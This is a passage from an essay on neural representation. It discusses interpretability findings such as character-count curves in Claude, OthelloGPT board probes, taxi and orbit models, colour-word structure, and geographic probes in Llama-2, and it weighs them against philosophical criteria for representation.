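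### A curve of counts

To find out how the model keeps count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations in an early layer over all the tokens at which a line had reached a given number of characters, for each number from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these 150 averages. In those dimensions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve, a little like a coiled spring. Ten components of the activations each respond to one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and weaken as the next component begins to respond. The researchers compare these components to place cells.

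A curve can store this many counts better than a straight line because it can keep the points distinct at similar distances from the centre of the space. Points on a line would either crowd together or extend far from the centre. The model can also rotate a curve so that one part moves onto another, which is impossible with a line.

But the curve bends, so the straight-line distance between two patterns is an unreliable guide to the difference between their counts. As two counts move apart, their patterns become less alike and then somewhat more alike again. Distance along the curve is a better candidate for the relation the model uses, and experiments on similar curves in other tasks support this. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations along the curve changes a model's behaviour in natural ways,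 while pushing them in a straight line takes them off the curve and produces unnatural outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds the same contrast when researchers try to shift a language model's predictions to a chosen distribution.

### Turning one curve against another

The model stores the length of each finished line at the newline that ends it, and these lengths form their own curve. To tell whether the current line is nearly full, the model has to compare a point on the curve of character counts with a point on the curve of line lengths.

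*Attention heads* compare the count with the line width. A head passes information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting each earlier token by how well its pattern matches the current pattern after the head has transformed both. In the model's ordinary activations, a count is most similar to the equal width, but only weakly, with a similarity of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, turn the curves so that each count matches a slightly larger width almost perfectly.

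We can simplify this by supposing that both curves are circles with 2° for each character, and that the head turns every count forward by 16°, or eight characters. (These numbers are invented.)

| Count | Angle after turning | Line width | Angle of width | Match (cosine of the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60° + 16° = 76° | 50 | 100° | 0.91 |
| 42 | 84° + 16° = 100° | 50 | 100° | 1 |
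| 42 | 84° + 16° = 100° | 80 | 160° | 0.5 |
| 72 | 144° + 16° = 160° | 80 | 160° | 1 |

The match is perfect when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. The head therefore gives the newline its greatest weight when the line is nearly full, without a separate rule for each width.

One boundary head is not enough because its output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate most words that fit from most that do not.

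In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that attention heads are powerful because they let a network exploit relations between its activations, which they do in the matching step. Mallory contrasts them with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses earlier input into one state and has no operation for comparing activations in this way.

### Changing the count

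Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by altering it. When they removed the dimensions that contain the counts, the model became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. In the passage about aluminum, they also subtracted the average pattern for the true count, 42, and added the one for another count. Doing this within the curve's six dimensions was enough to change the model's prediction of a newline. Changing the model's estimate of the room left on the line also changed the prediction.

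Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length. The patterns that represent these two quantities lie on matching curves, as in Claude. The researchers intervened on the target length rather than the current position. In one experiment, the model read two random strings of, say, 40 characters and the start of a third. The researchers replaced its activations at the marks that ended the first two strings with activations from strings of, say, 15 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end after about 15. The same heads also seem to operate near the ends of tweets, lines of haiku and cells in text tables.

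These experiments are close to the one that would settle whether people judge similarity by neural distance, a question fMRI cannot settle. A stricter test would shift the count and the width by the same amount. If the model uses only the gap between them, changing a count of 42 and a width of 50 to 72 and 80 should not change its decision about the next word.

Other models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of models on text wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7 per cent of newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone does not explain accuracy. The GPT-2 model whose activations T-Tech examined had a less orderly curve, and the position was harder to read from it with a probe. The position was easiest to read somewhat later in these models than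 in Claude. T-Tech did not intervene on the curves, so the study shows only that orderly curves correlate with good line breaks.

### Characters, tokens and centimetres

Shea's definition requires processing to be systematically sensitive to a relation between vehicles. Here the vehicles are the patterns for the current count and the line width, and the relation is how far the count is behind the width along the curves. A gap of eight characters has much the same effect at a count of 42 as at 72. If the model had instead responded separately to each pair of count and width, like the bees with a jumbled list of distances, the order of the patterns would not have mattered.

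The corresponding relation in the text is the difference between the line width and the number of characters so far. This difference matters to the model's task because pre-training shaped the model to predict the next token, and in wrapped text the remaining space helps determine whether that token is a newline. The outcome is also robust, since the model predicts newlines correctly at many widths. The gap between the two patterns stands for a relation between the things those patterns represent, unlike the difference between the directions of a person's eyes, which indicates the distance to an object. In this respect the model resembles the greenhouse controller with its thermometers connected.

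It is less obvious that the model counts *characters*. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads in the first layer start from the number of tokens since the last newline, in effect multiply it by an average length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One head defaults to an estimate of 40 characters when the newline is about eight tokens back, and shifts to between 10 and 35 if the tokens are short. The pattern for 40 characters therefore also correlates with the number of tokens since the newline.

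Suppose two lines, each limited to 50 characters, have both reached ten tokens, and the next word needs seven characters, including its space.

| Tokens so far | Average length | Characters so far | Room left | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 20 | fits |
| 10 | 4.8 | 48 | 2 | does not fit |

Both lines have the same number of tokens, so the token count cannot explain how the model gets both right. It helps only to the extent that it correlates with the character count, so the explanation is mediated by the character count. The correction for token length supports the same conclusion, because it makes the patterns track characters more closely and tokens less closely.

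The model might instead represent distance on the page in centimetres, since in a fixed-width font the space left on a line is proportional to the number of characters that still fit. But when a program has wrapped the text by counting characters, that distance explains why a newline is correct only because it corresponds to a number of characters.

Under Shea's evidential test, it also matters whether success depends on how accurate the correspondence is, and the results on this are mixed. Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, which misplaced newlines by an average of 13.5 characters. Removing the three dimensions that contained the curve made the errors much larger, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to bring its counts closer to an ideal spiral, without any feedback on its newlines, and the average error fell to 7.3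 characters. Training the model directly on newlines reduced the error to 4.6 characters, although the spiral became only slightly more regular.

Copying the improved spiral from either trained version into the original model, however, reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes elsewhere. The model clearly depends on the count, but making only the count more accurate hardly helps. Perhaps the original count was already accurate enough, or the rest of the original model could not use a more accurate one.

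### When the count goes wrong

Programmers record changes to files in a format called a *diff*, in which the string @@ marks off part of a line. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting characters after the @@ instead of at the newline. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but attend to an @@ if there is one. Inserting @@ into the passage about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, made these heads attend partly to the @@ and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

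They also tried 180 different two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left a newline as the most likely next token. A few, mostly symbols from computer code, had a much larger effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, which makes it less likely that the strings worked only by making the passage look like code. Better evidence comes from asking the model which of two pieces of text is shorter. Inserting @@ into one piece changed the answer, but when the text *after* the @@ was longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece, as we would expect if it measured from the @@.

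Suppose the @@ takes up the 19th and 20th characters of the 42-character line and the count restarts after it. The model's activations would then have the pattern for 22 characters, so there would seem to be room for 28 more, enough for "aluminum". If the pattern represents the number of characters since the last newline, it is wrong, and this mistake explains why the model does not start a new line.

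A critic could say that the pattern correctly represents the number of characters since the last newline *or @@*. This is the disjunction problem again, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

If content depends on function, the model's count represents how many characters count towards a line's limit, because tracking that number helped the model during training. In prose, these characters start at the newline, while in a diff they may start after an @@. This content explains the model's success with both kinds of text. On this account, the derailed count in the passage about aluminum is a misrepresentation, because the @@ has no such role there. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the model misapplies what it learned about @@ from diffs.

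### Content within text

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) discusses a challenge to the view that language models represent the world. Many such models take in and produce only text, and learn almost entirely from it. If their activations mirror something outside language, this may be a side effect of a closer match with how people use words. In that case, the activations would not represent anything beyond word use.

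The character count avoids this worry because characters are part of text. Researchers can test whether the model exploits the correspondence without having to show that the model is connected to anything outside text.

Even so, the model's input doesn't include the characters it counts. The input consists of tokens, and the model has to learn their lengths from regularities in its training text.

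## A network trained on moves in the game Othello

The sequence of moves in a game of Othello determines the position on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of eight rows and eight columns, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, White starts on D5 and E4, and a game might begin like this:

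| Move | Player | Disc that changes colour | Colour of D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4 | Black | E4 | white |
| D3 | White | D4 | white |
| C6 | Black | D5 | black |
| D6 | White | D5 | white |
| C5 | Black | D5 | black |

The disc on D5 changes colour three times, although nobody plays on D5.

The network's input for this opening is five tokens, one for each move, and nothing in them indicates that C5 is next to C6. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

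### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer of the network, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network. But a probe with an extra layer can do some computing itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board state.

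Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. The categories "mine" and "yours" suit the task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

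Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Li and colleagues had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers otherwise drew on information from before the change. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

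Later work has mostly confirmed these findings. Yuan and Søgaard report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that seven different language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board, and that the features they learned were similar to one another. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar probe and intervention results for chess.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and its representation of the board became less accurate. Changing that representation still changed the network's predictions at this stage, so the network probably uses it alongside other ways of finding legal moves.

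### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

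Harding turns each criterion into a test. A pattern meets the information criterion if a probe can identify the property from activations it was not trained on. The patterns found by the Othello probes clearly meet this criterion.

Researchers test whether a system uses information by making that information less certain, leaving other information unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. The Othello interventions replace the information instead, which is at least as informative. They also had the expected effects. When Li and colleagues changed squares one at a time, a predicted move depended most on the squares that made it legal. It is less certain that each intervention left everything else unchanged, since their method doesn't prevent a change to one square from disturbing others. But such disturbances would often have changed the legal moves too, and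 the predictions contained very few errors.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a mistake in the network's output and correct the internal state. If that also corrects the output, the state was misrepresenting the property. Li and colleagues did the reverse. They made a correct state wrong, and the network predicted moves that were illegal in the actual game. This shows that the state can be wrong, but not that the network's own mistakes come from wrong states. A second network, which they trained on about 112,000 games by human players, would be a better subject because 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. Researchers could check whether its internal board was wrong in those cases, and whether correcting it produced legal moves.

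Not everyone thinks the misrepresentation criterion is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes, since the paper's account already requires accuracy and use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. A traveller who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This is true of paper maps, which get their content from their makers. A network's activations have no such source of content, so if success doesn't help determine what they represent, something else must.

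Harding doesn't offer the criteria as a complete theory. They give little guidance on which of several closely related properties a state represents, and she accepts that this may be indeterminate if experimenters can't change one property without changing another.

### Separate squares or a connected board

Even if all sixty-four probes, one for each square of the board, are accurate, they could be reading sixty-four separate detectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* illustrates the discovery with a story in which something that calls out legal moves turns out to keep two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The grid is misleading, because the probes show that the network has something like a seed for each square, but not that the seeds form a grid or that their arrangement affects the network's predictions.

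Li and colleagues found weak evidence of a grid. Each probe picks out a direction in activation space, and when they plotted these directions and joined those for neighbouring squares, the result looked like a distorted board. But a random network produced a jumbled version of this shape, and the shape may only reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and finds structure that the separate probes share. This suggests that the code is organised, like the honeybee's, but not that later processing compares one square's state with another's.

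Legal moves in Othello depend on lines of discs, so it matters to the task which squares are neighbours. To use this information systematically, the network would need its states for neighbouring squares to be related in a way that had the same effect anywhere on the board, as the gap between two counts does when a language model breaks lines. But the network could instead learn each pattern of discs separately. For example, an empty A1 is a legal move if A2 holds an opponent's disc and A3 holds the player's own. There are 960 such patterns, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs, which is few enough for a network with 25 million parameters to learn one by one.

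There is some evidence for piecemeal learning. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow rules, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite an analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello network. If the network works this way, its states still represent squares, because each state's correlation with its square helps explain why the predicted moves are legal. But no relation among the states would represent that two squares are neighbours.

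A possible test would be to remove one pattern from the training games, such as trapping exactly four discs along the bottom edge, and see whether the network still treats such moves as legal. Leaving out the games that opened with C5 did not test this, because the remaining games would contain almost all the same patterns.

### A board or a class of move sequences

The network might not represent a board at all. If Black plays C5 before C6 in the opening above, instead of after it, the final position is the same, so exactly the same moves can follow. Let L(s) be the set of all continuations that the rules allow after a sequence of moves s. Two sequences s and t belong to the same class if

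L(s) = L(t).

A sceptic could say that the network represents only which class the moves so far belong to.

This may not differ from representing a board. A program generated the training games, so there were no real discs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the rules together determine the board at every step. The "board" is therefore an abstract position that contains no information beyond the moves and rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that the simplest machine for checking whether sequences are legal has one state for each class of sequences. For most purposes, then, an abstract position and a class of sequences are equivalent.

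Some board positions correspond to no class of move sequences, because no legal game can reach them. Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal board to 1,000 such positions. Yet the network predicted the moves that would be legal there, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. The sceptic could reply that an unreachable position still allows certain continuations, and that the network represents this set of continuations. But changing a single disc changes the set in a particular way, and the only evident explanation is where the other discs lie.

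Other cases support the sceptic. Two finished games may have different winners, but neither allows any further moves, so both belong to the same class. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing them. This may be partly why the board decoded from the network becomes less accurate late in the game.

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues suggests that networks sometimes group positions even more coarsely, by their legal *next* moves. Suppose the first four squares of a row are either

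- mine, yours, yours, empty, or
- mine, mine, yours, empty.

The current player can move to the empty square in both cases. When the researchers trained networks with another design, Mamba, to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right next moves. They also trained Othello networks, including a transformer, on small data sets that labeled each board 0 or 1 at random, then checked how the networks labeled new sequences. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal next moves.

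Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks, but their other results suggest that this needs qualifying. When trained further to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The legal next moves don't determine which colour has more discs, so the network had probably kept information about the board beyond those moves.

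Shea's requirement of an unmediated explanation helps decide between the readings. Past moves make a prediction legal only through the position they produce, and *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that the same moves produce different boards under different rules. Saying that a prediction was legal because it was among the allowed continuations only restates that it was legal. The position directly explains why the move is legal, because in that position the move traps a disc. The best candidate for the content is therefore that a given square is mine, yours or empty, at least where this affects later moves.

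This content does not concern physical discs. If two people played one of the games on a wooden board, the network's states would correlate with the discs, but only because the players put them where the moves required. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses the Othello probes as a case study in arguing that language models represent the world. The probes support this only in the limited sense that the board position is outside the network. Whether pre-training can select for states about physical things is a separate question.

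### Taxi routes and an impossible map

A network can also succeed without an accurate internal map. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers gave a possible next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the transformers' routes, it included streets with physically impossible orientations and others that passed over the streets around them. The transformers also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

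The researchers use a version of Connect 4 to show that correct next steps can be weak evidence that a network tracks positions. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a column is a legal choice until it fills up. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, will choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions. The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same journeys from there, and routes to different intersections should allow different ones. The taxi networks and some Othello networks did much worse on tests of this kind than on tests of single next steps.

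The taxi networks could represent their location without representing how locations are connected, like a rat whose place cells respond to places but have no links with one another. For ordinary trips, they might only need to associate each pair of location and destination with a good next turn. Their directions were already nearly perfect, so a more accurate map could hardly improve them. By Shea's evidential test, there is therefore little reason to think that a correspondence with the street layout explains this success. An accurate map would help with detours, but the networks failed at those. The researchers reconstructed the map from the network's output, so it isn't a vehicle inside the network. Its strange streets show that the routes don't fit together, but not what the activations represent.

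### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, and then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

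In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, the tokens matched the order of the intervals only roughly, and the points of a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. The network still predicted orbits very accurately. Liu and colleagues allow that later layers may have recovered the positions in a more complicated form. Alternatively, the network may have learned many separate regularities that a poor map of space didn't disrupt.

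When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data, transformers learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed states that corresponded to Newtonian forces.

Both methods can predict where a planet will go. A network that fits ellipses succeeds directly because its states match the shape of the orbit. Gravity explains why the orbit has that shape, but the network can continue the curve without representing any force.

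## Colours and cities in language models trained on text

A program generated the games that trained the Othello network, so the moves were about nothing beyond the game. But people write ordinary text about things like coconuts, colours and cities, which a language model trained only on text never encounters. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that such a model therefore cannot learn what the text means.

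### An octopus on a telegraph line

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

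The octopus may go undetected as long as A only chats about her day. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but B used to praise messages with similar wording, so it sends back the same praise. A is satisfied because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, since it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to anything.

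They tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models usually give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute the argument, because the octopus might learn from enough messages to respond to mentions of bears and sticks with something about shouting and waving, and still have no inner state that is about sticks.

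Bender and Koller are mainly concerned with understanding, which they define as working out what a speaker intends to communicate. Williams uses their story to ask whether any state inside a model that handles only text could represent something outside text. The story is most persuasive if causes and correlations are the only things that can make a state represent something. The octopus's states do correlate a little with things outside text. One might correlate with the word "coconut", which people sometimes use when there is a coconut nearby. But as Williams points out, people also talk about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the link between the word and the thing is unreliable.

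### How structure might supply reference

In 2023 Anders Søgaard, who studies language models, replied that similarity of structure could connect words to things. He imagines a radio with a pattern-finding program and a single-pixel camera. The program learns from talk shows that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in slightly different ones. If the differences in how people use the words match the differences between the colours the camera registers, the radio may be able to pair each word with its colour, even though nobody has ever shown it anything yellow.

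Suppose, with invented numbers, that purple differs from violet by 1 and from yellow by 6, and that violet differs from yellow by 6.5. The radio has picked up three unfamiliar words, K, L and M. K's use differs from L's by 1 and from M's by 6, and L's use differs from M's by 6.5. Only one of the six ways to match the words to the colours preserves all the differences, so K must be purple, L violet and M yellow. If all the differences were equal, any of the six would fit.

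This reply is ingenious, but it has the weakness that Newman found in Russell's theory. Three villages that are 1, 6 and 6.5 kilometres apart would fit the three words just as well as the colours do. A bigger vocabulary would make such accidental matches rarer. But the radio's camera supplies only colours to choose from, which is an advantage that a language model lacks.

Søgaard later looked for such a match in real models with Li, Kementchedjhieva and another co-author. Their paper, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), compared language models with vision models, which process only images. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's activations over many pictures and a language model's activations for the corresponding word over many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of these pairs of averages to find the rotation that best aligned the two activation spaces,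 and tested it on the rest.

In this test, each picture had 79,059 possible words. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent by chance, and it was the nearest word about 5 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the language model with the length and frequency of each word, the right word was among the nearest 100 only 0.6 per cent of the time. Larger language models matched the vision models better.

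Li and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model must be modelling the world, because only the world could have influenced both. But people influenced both too, by writing the text, choosing what to photograph and sorting the photographs under English names. The vision models that matched best had trained on such categories. Those trained on unlabelled images matched less well, though still far better than chance. The rotation also depended on pairs that people had already matched, whereas Søgaard's radio had no such pairs.

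### Colour words in models that have never seen colour

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the relations between colours show up in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers used data from 51 people who had each named 330 coloured chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they calculated the average position of the chips given that name in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare these distances with the differences between a model's activation patterns for the colour words.

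They measured the match with a statistic called Kendall's τ. One comparison might ask whether the model agrees with the colour space that violet is more like purple than like olive. Over all such comparisons,

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons.

For colour words in simple sentences, τ was 0.24 at BERT's best layer. Ignoring ties, that means BERT's representations matched the colour space in 62 per cent of comparisons and differed from it in 38 per cent. The match was modest, but the researchers found no significant match when they shuffled the colours at random.

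The researchers also tried much simpler methods. Statistics on which words occur within three words of each colour term, computed without a neural network, gave a τ of 0.17. FastText, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector, gave 0.23. On a second measure, based on a linear probe, BERT scored 0.76 and the simple statistics scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Much of the structure of colour is therefore present in the way words occur together, and a model could learn it from those patterns alone.

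The differences between colour words also suggest that usage matters. Words that describe a wide variety of things matched the colour space better than words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". The models may still have learned something about colour. Abdou and colleagues note that people blind from birth know a surprising amount about which colours are similar, and much of that knowledge may come from language.

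### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a closer match in a much larger set of names. They gave models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families the names of places, people, artworks and news stories, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Without training the models any further, they trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from these activations. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70b. An R² of 1 means a probe's predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

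| What the probe predicted | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

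Larger models did better, and more complicated probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the probes might be creating the map. Suppose the model has a separate label for each country and no other information about location. A probe could learn to assign a latitude of 46° north to anything labelled France and 62° to anything labelled Sweden. It would then place every French town in the middle of France. The predictions would form a fairly good world map, even though only the probe contained information about where the countries are.

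To test whether the model itself has a map, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on every country except one and used them to locate places in the missing country. For each place, they calculated the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, the average was 0.071 when the probes' training data included the country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map, because it might instead have a hierarchy of labels for regions that cut across national borders.

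*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses their data to study Llama-2-7b with more flexible probes, which can find curved arrangements of dates and places. Better probes describe the correspondence more accurately, but they can't show that the model uses it.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that language models use information about place and time by changing individual neurons whose activity closely tracks location or date. When they set one "time" neuron in Llama-2-7b to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a well-known song, film or book was written. When they switched off a "space" neuron, the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence saying that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

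These neurons affect what the model writes. But "Etna" and "Europe" also occur together in text, so a neuron that tracked only word use could have had the same effect. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered the rough positions of a few hundred cities from how often their names occur together. A related study found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so the statistics of a text can evidently have the structure of a map even when the place is imaginary.

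### A match with the world or with word use

Williams worries that a match with the world may be a side effect of a match with word use. This worry applies directly to colour words. If the match with word use is enough to explain a model's success, any explanation based on colour would be mediated in Shea's sense.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that text-trained models can refer to the world, but it too holds that structural correspondence alone is not enough. Williams divides what is missing into two questions: whether later processing is *causally sensitive* to the relation between the patterns, and whether the correspondence is *relevant to success*, so that a closer match would improve the model's performance.

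### Turning Poland into Warsaw

Williams's main evidence of causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 Medium a question about the capital of France, with its answer, then the same question about Poland. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the pattern it receives, and researchers can convert the pattern into a prediction after any layer. The most likely word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19 added its vector.

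The same vector could work for other countries. In an invented example with only two dimensions, the pattern for Poland is (1, 4) and the pattern for Warsaw is (4, 6), so the layer adds (3, 2) to get from Poland to Warsaw. If China is at (6, 1) and Beijing is at (9, 3), adding (3, 2) to China gives Beijing. Every country's pattern would then stand in the same relation to its capital's pattern.

Merullo and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector while the model read a meaningless list, unrelated to capitals, that repeated the words "table", "mug", "free" and the name of a country. Normally the model would repeat the country's name. With the vector in place, the right capital rose on average from about the tenth most likely word to about the third. It came first in 21.3 per cent of cases, but in about 37 per cent the vector had no real effect. The researchers suspect the model had never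 learned a strong link between some countries and their capitals, especially for countries that rarely appear in text. Occasionally the vector led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

The experiment is good evidence that the model can get from one pattern to another by a step that works for many countries. This step resembles the movement of the toy car's pin along the card, but it is only partly systematic, because it has no effect in more than a third of cases. The researchers found a more reliable vector for capitalising a word's first letter, which had no effect in only 4 per cent of cases. That vector relates one written form to another, so its reliability is not evidence about whether the model represents anything outside text.

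Williams speculates that the model works out the difference between the patterns for France and Paris and then applies it to Poland. If so, the model compares patterns directly. But it might instead have learned a fixed vector for capitals during training, which the question triggers. In either case, the experiment doesn't show whether the relation between the patterns stands for the relation between a country and its capital or for a relation between two words that often appear together.

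### Pushing Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing whether a correspondence matters to success. They trained a probe to read latitude and longitude from GPT-Neo, a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then asked the model to complete a sentence saying which country a named city is in. While the model processed the sentence, they changed its pattern for the city in small steps, moving the probe's estimate either towards the city's true location or away from it.

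Moving the estimates closer to the truth barely helped. The model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points, and the right country was among its five most likely words 0.35 percentage points more often. Moving the estimates away from the truth reduced both rates almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

That may be right, but the difference could also arise because a push away from the true location has no endpoint, unlike a push towards it. After 80 steps in the wrong direction, the pattern may have been unlike anything that occurred in training, which could ruin the model's answers whatever the pattern represented.

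Another of their experiments avoids this problem by moving GPT-Neo's pattern for Tokyo towards a definite destination, the location of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier then predicted the country from the model's last layer. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as we would expect if the pattern carried a location that later layers used. However, the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer, and the researchers had added the classifier, as they had the probe.

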